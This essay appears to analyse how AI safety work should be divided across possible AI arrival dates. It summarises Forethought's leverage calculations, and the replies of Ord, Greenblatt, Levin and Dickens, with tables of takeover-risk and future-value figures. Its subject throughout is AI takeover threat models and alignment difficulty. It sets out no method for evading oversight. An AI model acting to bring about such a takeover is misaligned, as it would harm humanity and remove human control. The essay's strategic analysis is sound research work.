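In Cook and Corlouer's model, every success is equally good, apart from a discount for lateness. But a future that escapes an AI takeover can still go badly, for example if a few people use AI to seize power, and how likely that is may depend on when AI arrives. Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill took this into account in a research note that Forethought published on 22 January 2026. They compared how much good extra effort would do if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They set aside how likely each date is, so their results are about leverage alone.

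### The three worlds

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | One of today's leading American companies | Probably the US, perhaps through a new company or a government project | The US or China, about equally likely |
| Takeoff | Fast, driven mainly by better software | Slower | Probably slowest |
| Society | Much like 2026, with little AI outside the software industry | A decade of experience with AI at the 2026 level or above | AI long since part of the economy |
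| AI safety field | Rich, but unable to spend most of its money in time | More time to grow and to find uses for money | Twenty more years of learning, but perhaps too few good ways to spend |

Taylor and MacAskill assume that longer timelines tend to bring a slower takeoff, and that both lower takeover risk. They keep this view even though they allow that today's language models may be unusually easy to align.

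### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

Let P be the chance of avoiding a takeover, and let V be the value of the future if people avoid one. On Forethought's scale, V is 0 if the future is no better than one after a takeover and 1 if it is the best achievable. The expected value of the future is then P × V. A project that raises P from P₀ to P₁ and V from V₀ to V₁ adds

(P₁ − P₀) × V₀ + P₁ × (V₁ − V₀).

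The first term is the project's takeover impact, which comes from making a takeover less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from improving futures without a takeover. Work to prevent AI-assisted coups and work that helps societies reason better about public questions both have trajectory impact. Many projects have both kinds of impact, but Taylor and MacAskill treat them separately.

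Higher takeover risk makes removing that risk more valuable and raising V less valuable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that takeover risk is 50% in the 2027 world and 20% in the 2045 world, and that V is 0.2 in both. Removing the risk would add 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 in 2027 but only 0.04 in 2045. Raising V from 0.2 to 0.3 would add 0.05 in 2027 and 0.08 in 2045, because takeover would wipe out half of the improved futures in the 2027 world and a fifth in the 2045 world.

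A safety measure that removes a tenth of takeover risk cuts it by five percentage points in the 2027 world and by two in the 2045 world. The larger benefit in 2027 disappears if that world is too unprepared for the measure to work.

### How good the future would be without a takeover

To compare takeover impact across the three dates, a planner needs V for each. Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible one, and that four kinds of failure would each make such a future very unlikely:

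- Fewer than 20 people end up controlling almost all the world's resources.
- Another catastrophe, such as a war between great powers or an engineered pandemic, causes extinction or does lasting damage to civilisation.
- Too few of the people with power have good enough starting values, meaning values that careful reflection would turn into very good ones.
- Reflection or bargaining fails. People might fix their values too early, for example, or groups with different values might threaten each other when they could have traded.

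V is the product of the chances of avoiding each failure. Each chance is conditional on people having avoided a takeover and the failures higher up the list. The table gives Taylor's figure first and MacAskill's second.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
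| Good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| **V as published** | **0.21 / 0.044** | **0.27 / 0.068** | **0.14 / 0.043** |
| V recalculated from the rows above | 0.210 / 0.044 | 0.275 / 0.068 | 0.157 / 0.042 |

Taylor's four inputs for 2045 multiply to 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.157, not 0.14 as she states. MacAskill's result for the same year is also off, but only by about 0.001. After these corrections, 2035 is still the best of the three dates in both sets of figures. In Taylor's corrected figures, 2027 beats 2045 by about a third, while MacAskill's figures for those two years are almost equal.

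Taylor's notes explain where her first row comes from. She gives China a 10%, 30% and 50% chance of gaining a decisive lead over the rest of the world at the three dates, and the United States 85%, 55% and 35%. If China gains that lead, she puts the risk of extreme concentration at about 50%. If the United States does, she puts the risk of a coup at 22%, 10% and 7%. For 2027 the total risk is

0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22 = 0.237,

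which matches her 76% chance of avoiding it. About four fifths of that risk comes from an American coup. By 2045 more than nine tenths comes from China.

The two authors differ most over values. MacAskill gives some weight to the view that only people broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism have good enough starting values, so he gives a less than 20% chance, at every date, that enough such people hold power. This difference cancels out when he compares dates, but it matters when choosing between reducing takeover risk and trajectory work. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover in the 2027 world is 60%. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point is then worth as much as raising V by 0.0035 on Taylor's figures, but only by about 0.0007 on MacAskill's, so trajectory work looks much more attractive to MacAskill.

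Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main reason the future looks worse on short timelines. Compared with 2035, though, that row of the table lowers V for 2027 by less than the values row or the last row does. Taylor's reductions are 5% for extreme concentration of power, 12% for values and 9% for the last row. MacAskill's are 7%, 18% and 17%. This may be because both authors also count milder concentration, such as power in the hands of 100 people, under values.

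### The break-even between 2027 and 2035

Suppose a project cuts takeover risk by a percentage points if AI research is automated by 2027, and an alternative cuts it by b points if that happens by 2035. On Taylor's figures, the first has more leverage if

a × 0.21 > b × 0.27,

that is, if a is at least 1.3 times b. On MacAskill's figures it has to be about 1.5 times b. Work on 2045 would have to cut takeover risk by 1.9 times as much as work on 2035 on Taylor's published figures, or 1.75 times once her 2045 result is corrected. MacAskill's figure is about 1.6.

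A planner then has to account for how likely she thinks each timeline is. If she thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the 2027 project must cut risk 2.6 to 3 times as much as the 2035 project to match it. If she thinks 2027 is twice as likely, the 2027 project can still be better with a risk reduction that is a quarter to a third smaller. Lifland and colleagues' November forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would put her closer to the second case.

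These thresholds are low compared with the differences in neglectedness that Cotton-Barratt's researchers expected, because the estimate covers only how good a saved future would be (V). Only a very large difference in V would outweigh a tenfold difference in how much other people are doing.

### Why the answer differs for researchers and funders

Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would pass the 2027 threshold. If AI comes that soon, the field will probably be short of talent like theirs rather than money.

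A rough calculation supports this. It uses the earlier illustrative figures for the AI safety field, 4,000 researcher-years of past work and a constant staff of 1,100. From the start of 2026, the total grows to 6,200 researcher-years by the end of 2027 and 15,000 by the end of 2035. With logarithmic returns, one more researcher-year cuts takeover risk 2.4 times as much in the 2027 world as in the 2035 world, well above the threshold of 1.3 to 1.5. Growth in the field would raise this ratio.

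The result changes for someone whose work mainly brings in other people. In Cotton-Barratt's growth model, adding 1% to past work adds 1% to the total at any deadline. If the same past research is relevant to both dates, the extra work reduces takeover risk equally in both worlds, and 2035 is the better target because V is higher. So an experienced researcher who spends the year on experiments should probably aim at 2027, while one who spends it building a training programme should aim later.

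Funders can also wait. The effective altruism movement's membership and committed money have grown by about 10 to 25% a year, excluding money from the collapsed exchange FTX. At those rates, a dollar saved in 2027 becomes between two and six dollars by 2035. That roughly offsets or outweighs the 2.4-fold drop in what each unit of work achieves, so money for 2027 fails the test. If the whole field's spending grows just as quickly, the two effects cancel, and 2035 is still favoured because V is higher then.

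Money may also buy more in a later, slower takeoff. A charity that wants to spend $10 billion on safety research in 2027 has to find and train the researchers first. If it could use controlled human-level AI systems instead, it could run as many copies as it could afford. Taylor and MacAskill therefore advise funders to concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035. Their advice assumes that these systems would be available long enough to do useful research before far stronger ones arrive.

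The best use of resources also depends on the project. Detailed plans for applying existing safety methods and investments in the companies now leading are most valuable if AI comes soon. Backing candidates for state office who might reach national office ten years later makes little sense if AI comes in 2027. Some work is useful on several timelines. For example, a research group that forms to prepare for 2027 will still exist in 2030, and can move on to other problems if AI hasn't arrived.

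### Work on the quality of the future

For trajectory work, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend focusing on the 2045 world. They expect a takeover to be less likely on longer timelines, and an improvement counts only if people avoid one. With the invented takeover risks above (50% in 2027 and 20% in 2045), the same improvement in V is worth 1.6 times as much in 2045 as in 2027.

But they couldn't tell whether the improvements available by then would be larger or smaller. People would have time to understand the problem. Researchers have studied some of the dangers, including AI-enabled coups, in depth only in the past few years. On the other hand, the AI safety community has unusually good access to today's leading companies. A safety researcher who thinks AI systems might be conscious can explain her concern to people who train them. She would probably find it harder to reach the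 people running a secret government project, and harder still if that project were Chinese.

One commenter on Ord's essay about broad timelines objected that many people study problems besides alignment on the assumption that there is plenty of time, but hardly any of that research explains how anyone would solve those problems if AI came soon. His best answer was to pause AI development. This is a fair objection to putting nearly everything into 2045, because if AI arrived early, nobody would be ready to deal with coups or hasty decisions about values. But it doesn't show that more trajectory work aimed at 2027 would succeed.

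### How firm the estimates are

Taylor and MacAskill present the calculation mainly to illustrate that V matters. Taylor describes many of her figures as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the last row. Before the exercise, both thought V would probably be higher on longer timelines, because short ones seemed so chaotic. Afterwards, they thought that a slightly different model, or the same one on another day, could easily have made 2027 the best date.

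China's growing influence was a major reason they changed their minds. Taylor and MacAskill give two reasons why the United States might lose its lead if AI takes longer, though one reader objected that the note barely explains this. China could learn to make advanced chips itself, and it may be better at expanding industrial production quickly, which would matter more in a later takeoff driven by making more chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* partly agrees, although it argues that America is ahead in the near term. It expects China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if American sanctions stay as leaky as they are, or in the late 2030s if the United States enforces and extends them. It accepts that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came in the 2030s. The premise that the United States would lose its lead is therefore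 reasonable, but it depends on American sanctions policy, which could change.

Even without that premise, 2035 would still be the best date on Taylor's figures. If China's chance of a decisive lead stayed at 10% and the American chance were 75% at both later dates, V would be about 0.30 in 2035 and 0.19 in 2045. This change affects only the first row. Both authors' lower rows also assume that an open society is more likely to end up with good values. MacAskill is not certain of this, and suggests that after AGI, floods of persuasive but false ideas might be so dangerous that state control of information would help.

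Taylor assumes that longer timelines go with slower takeoff, which has a moderate effect on her break-even. This assumption is one reason she lowers the risk of an American coup from 22% in 2027 to 10% in 2035. If takeoff were as fast in 2035 as in 2027 and the risk stayed at 22%, V in 2035 would fall to 0.25 and her break-even would fall from 1.3 to 1.2. Davidson's model supports only a weak link between timelines and the speed of AI research, so Taylor's true break-even may be closer to 1.2.

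A planner's view of what makes a future good matters more. Taylor and MacAskill give almost no value to a future that is free and peaceful but far from the best possible. If a planner instead thinks that avoiding a takeover, extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes secures half of the achievable value, and that only the other half depends on the last two rows, V for 2035 is 10% higher than for 2027 on Taylor's inputs and 9% higher on MacAskill's. The threshold then drops to about 1.1, and it matters much less whether AI comes early or late. The threshold is 1 for a planner who cares only about preventing a takeover.

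### If early AI is easier to align

The break-even threshold of 1.3 to 1.5 is a ratio of two values of V, both for futures in which people have already avoided a takeover. Making early alignment intrinsically easier therefore leaves the threshold almost unchanged, but it does affect whether work on 2027 can reach it.

Suppose takeover risk in 2035 is 30%, and the success curve is logistic, as in Cook and Corlouer's model. One more unit of preparedness then cuts takeover risk by an amount proportional to

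risk × (1 − risk),

which is largest when the risk is 50%. Suppose also that easier alignment would triple the odds of avoiding a takeover in the 2027 world. The last two columns show how many times more preparedness a researcher-year must add in the 2027 world than in the 2035 world for work on 2027 to break even.

| 2027 takeover risk if early AI is no easier | 2027 takeover risk if it is easier | Advantage required if no easier | Advantage required if easier |
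|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 3.0 to 3.5 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| 75% | 50% | 1.5 to 1.7 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| 50% | 25% | 1.1 to 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| 25% | 10% | 1.5 to 1.7 | 3.0 to 3.5 |

If preparedness grows with the logarithm of total work, the illustrative field figures give an advantage of 2.4. That is enough in the two middle rows whether or not early AI is easier to align. In the top row, easier alignment means that extra work could help in a 2027 world that was nearly hopeless, so a pessimist who accepts Byrnes's argument should move towards early work. In the bottom row, easier alignment weakens the case for early work, because a world that was already fairly safe becomes so safe that extra work achieves little.

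Easier alignment might also raise the threshold slightly. Taylor reasoned that a society that survives a fast, early takeoff must be quite competent, so it would probably handle later problems well too. If alignment was easy, survival is weaker evidence of competence. Lowering her 2027 figure for the last row from 50% to 45% for this reason would raise her break-even from 1.3 to 1.45.

The effect on trajectory work is larger. If easier alignment raises the chance of avoiding a takeover in the 2027 world from 50% to 75%, and the chance in 2045 stays at 80%, the advantage of the later date falls from 60% to 7%. The choice of date would then depend almost entirely on whether people can make larger improvements by 2045, the question Taylor and MacAskill couldn't answer.

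## Greenblatt, Levin and Ord on the extra weight for short timelines

Taylor and MacAskill left out how likely each date is, so their comparison can't show how much effort the AI safety field as a whole should put into preparing for early AI. Toby Ord took up that question in March 2026, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more against early AI. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety hedge strongly, and may even be "actively betting on it coming early".

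Ryan Greenblatt replied that most of them should focus on short timelines anyway. Trevor Levin later combined Greenblatt's views with rough guesses about leverage and estimated that 44% of effort should go to the period before 2029.

### Ord's case for a broad portfolio

Ord argues that nobody should settle on a narrow range of dates while well-informed forecasters disagree so widely. Individual forecasters are unsure too. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would come within a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord split that forecast by American presidential term and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later ones. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have had about a two-thirds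 chance of being wrong.

Ord points out that by 2035 different companies may be in the lead, American export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry, and unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI regulation. He is therefore wary of plans that depend on who holds power now, and more open to plans that look unrealistic today.

Ord also thinks the field underrates work that takes five years or more to pay off, such as founding a research field or training students. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to start a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These cases show how large the payoff can be, but Ord chose them knowing that they had succeeded, so they are weak evidence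 of how the average attempt turns out.

His most useful example is a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of its value. He accepts that the field being neglected now is another reason to prefer quick work, and sometimes a stronger one than the risk of finishing too late. Even so, he guesses that if a person's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years, it would still be the best about half the time after considering them.

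Ord restated this view in an interview recorded in July. He agreed that short-timeline work is more concrete, more neglected and aimed at the period when society is least prepared, but he rejected blanket advice to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two. He compared the situation to a town near a volcano, where experts disagree about whether an eruption is one year away or ten. The town needs an evacuation plan now, but should also start on the earthworks that could divert the lava later. Nobody has to work on both, so people who can achieve something soon should carry on, while someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't give it up because AI might come first.

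### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt agreed that people should be unsure about dates, but he puts more probability on early ones. In March he gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He also gave several reasons why work on short timelines has more leverage:

- Early AI is more neglected, as Cotton-Barratt had argued in 2015.
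- It is easier to target, because less will have changed by the time it arrives.
- It is riskier, and he thinks riskier worlds offer more leverage for most kinds of work.
- People think better about a problem that feels near and practical.

Cotton-Barratt had treated this last tendency as a possible source of bias, whereas Greenblatt expects it to reduce bias.

Ord accepts much of this, so the two differ mainly over how likely early AI is and how much extra leverage it has. Suppose someone has to choose between work that helps immediately and a project that helps only after five years. The table shows how many times as useful the slow project has to be, once finished, to be the better choice.

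| Chance that AI arrives within five years | Leverage is the same early and late | Leverage is three times as high early |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord) | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 50% (Greenblatt) | 2 | 4 |

Ord says a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. A project three times as useful would pass with Ord's probability even if early work had triple leverage, but with Greenblatt's probability it would pass only if early and late work had equal leverage. The gap between their dates is probably smaller than it looks, because Greenblatt's milestone is likely to come before Ord's transformative AI.

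### When riskier worlds offer more leverage

Greenblatt notes that his claim about riskier worlds depends on his views about the level of risk and which projects work best. On the logistic curve that Cook and Corlouer use, extra preparedness reduces takeover risk most when that risk is 50%. If the risk is 50% in early worlds and 10% in later ones, the difference in risk makes early work 2.8 times as valuable as later work, but only 1.2 times as valuable if the later risk is 30%. If the early risk is 90% and the later risk is 30%, the difference makes early work less than half as valuable as later work.

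Neglectedness and risk can also overlap, since worlds with short timelines are riskier partly because people will have done less safety work by then. If returns to work are logarithmic, dividing by the total amount of work already accounts fully for this extra risk. A planner needs a separate adjustment for it only if she thinks the success curve has another shape, such as an S, and that adjustment could raise or lower the weight on short timelines.

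Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives one argument for optimists and one for pessimists, with opposite advice. Suppose AI has a 40% chance of coming early. An optimist thinks takeover risk is 25% if AI comes early and 5% if it comes late. Early AI then accounts for 10 of the 13 percentage points of total risk, so she has good reason to concentrate on it. A pessimist puts the two risks at 95% and 70%. Nine tenths of the chance of a good outcome then lies in worlds where AI comes late, so she might do better to work on those. A unit of early preparedness on the logistic curve is worth about four times as much as a unit of late preparedness to the optimist, and less than a quarter as much to the pessimist.

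Delaney finds the overall case for short timelines slightly stronger and suggests acting as though AI will arrive at the 30th percentile of one's own distribution. That would be around early 2029 on Greenblatt's forecast for the automation of AI research and around 2033 on Ord's forecast for transformative AI. These dates lead to quite different plans, since a policy career that starts with a two-year degree makes sense only under the later one.

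The argument from risk also applies only to work that prevents a takeover. Greenblatt has some sympathy for the view that much of the field should instead try to improve futures without a takeover, and that this work has more leverage on long timelines, as Forethought tentatively concluded. He currently rejects both claims but is very uncertain.

### How well the work carries over

Greenblatt's other main argument is that work for short timelines is usually still useful if AI comes late, whereas work for long timelines is less useful if AI comes early. This could justify focusing on early AI even without extra leverage.

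Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI has a 40% chance of coming early and a 60% chance of coming late, and that a project designed for one case is worth one unit if that case occurs. If each project is worthless in the other case, the early project has an expected value of 0.40 and the late one 0.60. If the early project instead keeps half its value when AI comes late, and the late project keeps a tenth of its value when AI comes early, the expected values become 0.70 and 0.64. The early project is then slightly better, even though early AI is less likely.

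Delaney adds that it is easier to recover from expecting AI too early than from expecting it too late. If AI hasn't arrived by 2030, people who prepared for 2028 can turn to something else, but people who prepared for 2040 can't recover the lost time if it arrives in 2028. The exception is work that has to build up over many years, such as growing a research community, because nobody can rush it at the end.

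If Byrnes is right and a brain-like system reaches superintelligence first, late AI would be harder to align and much less early work would carry over. If the early project in the example keeps only a tenth of its value, its total falls to 0.46, below the late project's 0.64.

Some short-timeline work could even do harm if AI comes late, though Greenblatt thinks this usually isn't a big problem. A reader of Forethought's essay was sceptical, because Anthropic and other companies seem to justify developing AI faster by saying that it may come soon and that careful developers should be in the lead. Another reader answered that people at AI companies can't change what the companies do, so the advice isn't meant for them. The first reader replied that it still applies to anyone who funds or supports those companies in the hope of reducing risk.

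Ord has a related worry about reputation. If people who warn about AI give the public the impression that it will transform the world by 2027, and it doesn't, they may have little influence in 2035. He also worries that they will compromise their principles to please politicians and companies that may no longer matter by then. A planner who looks only at whether a research result is still useful would miss both problems.

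### Levin's calculation

Levin set out his numbers in *Timelines to what?*, a post in Multiplier, the newsletter of Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. He thinks people should ask when the most important decisions about AI will be made, not just when AI will reach a certain capability. People have probably made some of those decisions already, and they will make others after the main milestones, when they decide how to use very capable AI.

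Greenblatt endorsed a rough distribution of this "decision importance" in conversation with Levin. It puts less weight on the next few years than his capability forecast does. He gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by September 2028, but only 15% of decision importance falls before 2029. Levin then multiplied each period's importance by his guess at the leverage of work aimed at it:

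| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Product | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 0.45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 0.13 | 13% |

The last column shows each product divided by their total, 1.03. Weighting by leverage moves the midpoint of the distribution from the end of 2034 to early 2030. This is a larger shift towards early dates than Delaney's rule would give, since that rule would put the focus in mid-2031 if applied to the same importance figures.

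Levin gives the example of someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make her 40% more effective each year until 2036, but she would miss two years of work. A simple comparison weights her work in each period by that period's share of decision importance. She scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 without the degree and 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 with it, so the degree is slightly better. If work before 2029 has triple the leverage, her score without the degree rises to 90, and starting work immediately is much better.

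The degree stops being worthwhile once early leverage is more than 1.2 times later leverage, so skipping it doesn't require a multiplier as high as 3. With a multiplier of 3, the degree would have to double her effectiveness to be worth taking. Someone who already has a job in which she can influence early decisions gives up more by leaving than this example assumes, and a student who can't yet get such a job gives up less.

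Levin adapted the multipliers from the median answers to a somewhat different question in the foundation's 2024 internal survey. He says they may be "totally wrong", but he finds the arguments for higher ratios about as good as those for lower ones. The next table keeps the one-third multiplier for AI after 2036 and changes only the multiplier for the period before 2029.

| Multiplier before 2029 | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
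|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 34% | 27% | 18% |
| 2 | 34% | 28% | 23% | 15% |
| 3 | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |

Even with a multiplier of 1, early AI's share of importance rises from 15% to 20%, because Levin's discount for late AI leaves more effort for every other period. The multiplier of 3 accounts for the rest of the increase, to 44%.

A change in forecasts could matter as much as the choice of multiplier. Suppose a planner, because of METR's November report, doubled the importance of the period before 2029 from 15% to 30% and shrank that of the other periods in proportion. That period's share of effort would rise from 44% to 65% with a multiplier of 3, and would still be 38% with a multiplier of 1.

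### Where a multiplier of 3 could come from

Levin condensed Greenblatt's reasons into two, neglectedness and tractability. The neglectedness argument is that other people, including world leaders, will join the effort later, and the situation should become less urgent as they find solutions. The tractability argument is that people preparing for early AI already know roughly which companies, methods and politicians will matter. Neither includes Greenblatt's argument that early worlds are riskier.

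These reasons could plausibly produce a multiplier of about 3. Under the earlier illustrative figures (4,000 researcher-years of past work at the start of 2026 and a constant staff of 1,100), total work reaches 7,300 researcher-years by the end of 2028 and 11,700 by the end of 2032. Under Cotton-Barratt's direct model, an extra researcher-year is worth 1.6 times as much for the earlier date, or 2.5 times as much if the staff grows by 25% a year. The researchers he surveyed in 2015 thought present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI as to late AI. Multiplying the two ratios by 1.5 gives a range of 2.4 to 3.8.

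Cotton-Barratt's growth model would give a multiplier closer to 1.5 for someone whose work mainly brings in other people, so Levin's 44% is a better guide for a researcher doing experiments than for the head of a training programme.

A planner who also raises the multiplier because early AI is dangerous may count that danger twice. The 15% may already include some of it, since decisions made when a takeover is a real possibility are important partly because of the danger. The idea that the situation will become less urgent over time also includes some of it.

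### What a difficulty correlation could add

The next table tests whether a multiplier of 3 would be justified solely because early AI was also intrinsically harder to align. It leaves out neglectedness and tractability and starts with a multiplier of 1 before 2029. The chance that alignment is hard depends on when AI arrives, and the percentages come from the earlier example of a planner who gives short timelines and hard alignment a 40% chance each. The last two columns show the share of effort for the period before 2029, depending on whether extra work achieves twice as much when alignment is hard as when it is easy, or only a fifth as much.

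| Correlation between short timelines and hard alignment | Chance of hard alignment, early / late | Share if work achieves twice as much when alignment is hard | Share if it achieves a fifth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 70% / 20% | 27% | 12% |
| +0.2 | 52% / 32% | 23% | 17% |
| None | 40% / 40% | 20% | 20% |
| −0.2 | 28% / 48% | 18% | 24% |

Even a strong positive correlation raises the share only about a quarter of the way from 20% to Levin's 44%. For a correlation of +0.5 to produce a multiplier of 3 on its own, work would have to achieve 21 times as much when alignment is hard as when it is easy. That could happen only if almost everything would go well without further effort when alignment is easy. If extra work achieves little when alignment is hard, the same correlation is a reason to give early AI a smaller share.

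The correlation could still change an allocation soundly based on neglectedness and tractability. With a multiplier of 3, a correlation of +0.5 would raise the early share from 44% to 52% if work achieves twice as much when alignment is hard, and lower it to 29% if work achieves a fifth as much.

### Slowing AI down instead

Michael Dickens objected to Ord's suspicion that the field already hedges enough. He is the commenter who complained that research on problems besides alignment rarely has an answer for short timelines. In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Dickens (2025) says those problems include mass unemployment, malevolent people using AI and a gradual loss of human control.

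In his reply to Ord, he made a similar argument about alignment. The shorter timelines are, the less likely researchers are to finish in time, and the stronger the case for slowing AI down instead. Since the field does a lot of alignment research and relatively little to lengthen timelines, he doesn't think it is hedging well against early AI. He leans towards a pause as the best plan even if timelines are long, but is less sure of that.

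A delay can help where extra staff can't. In the lie detector example, three more years would be enough even if the experiments had to happen one after another.

A delay also gives everyone in the field more time. Ten more researchers add 30 researcher-years over three years. For a field of 1,100 people, a delay of about ten days adds the same amount. So ten campaigners would add as much research time as ten researchers if they had a 1% chance of causing a three-year delay, and the required chance falls as the field grows. This comparison favours Dickens's view, though nobody knows whether ten more campaigners would have a 1% chance or a far smaller one.

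The example leaves out some downsides of delay. Computing power could accumulate during a long pause and make the eventual takeoff faster, as OpenAI argued in 2023. A long delay might also give another kind of AI time to overtake language models, which would be bad if that kind is harder to align. Delaney notes that the Trump administration may be unusually unwilling to listen to advocates of AI regulation, so attempts to slow AI may be more likely to succeed if timelines are long, when they are less needed.

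*Enough about AI timelines*, by the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that a strong intervention such as a pause is worth pursuing whether AI is near or far, and that a plan which depends on every small change in the forecasts is probably too fragile. This is reasonable advice about small changes, but large differences matter to campaigns too, since an international treaty that takes six years to negotiate can't help with AI that arrives in two years.

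Ord's views are closer to Dickens's than their exchange suggests. In the July interview he called for a moratorium on superintelligence, which he prefers to a pause because development wouldn't restart automatically. He recognised that a moratorium could leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race as soon as it ended, but he thought people might come to see the ban as normal. He also expects mass unemployment to make slowing AI more popular with voters, which is one reason he wants some people to prepare for longer timelines.

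### Whether the field already gives early AI too much

These judgements about the field's current effort are all impressions. Ord has seen many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones, but he says it is hard to know the full portfolio, and appeals don't show where people spend their time and money. Levin, who can see a major funder's decisions, isn't convinced that the field's split is far from the one he calculated. Dickens's complaint is mostly about the kind of work people do. Delaney suggests someone analyse how much effort goes towards each timeline.

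Although Greenblatt gives extra weight to short timelines, he argues elsewhere that funders spend too little on building a community of people who care about humanity's long-term future, and he partly blames Open Philanthropy. Delaney lists growing the AI safety community among the kinds of work best suited to medium and long timelines. If both are right, some work that is slow to take effect may deserve more money, even from a funder who expects AI soon.

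Spending figures alone wouldn't settle the dispute. Suppose an audit found that 60% of the field's effort was for AI arriving within five years, and suppose work on that period has three times the leverage of later work. With Ord's 20% chance of AI in that time, the right share is 43%, so the field would be putting too much effort into early AI. With Greenblatt's 50% chance, the right share is 75%, so it would be putting in too little.

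An auditor would also have to decide how to count work that is useful at several dates. A team that tests today's language models for deception is preparing for 2028, but its methods may still be useful in 2035. If half of the 60% were such work, the auditor could report that between 30% and 60% of the field's effort was for early AI.
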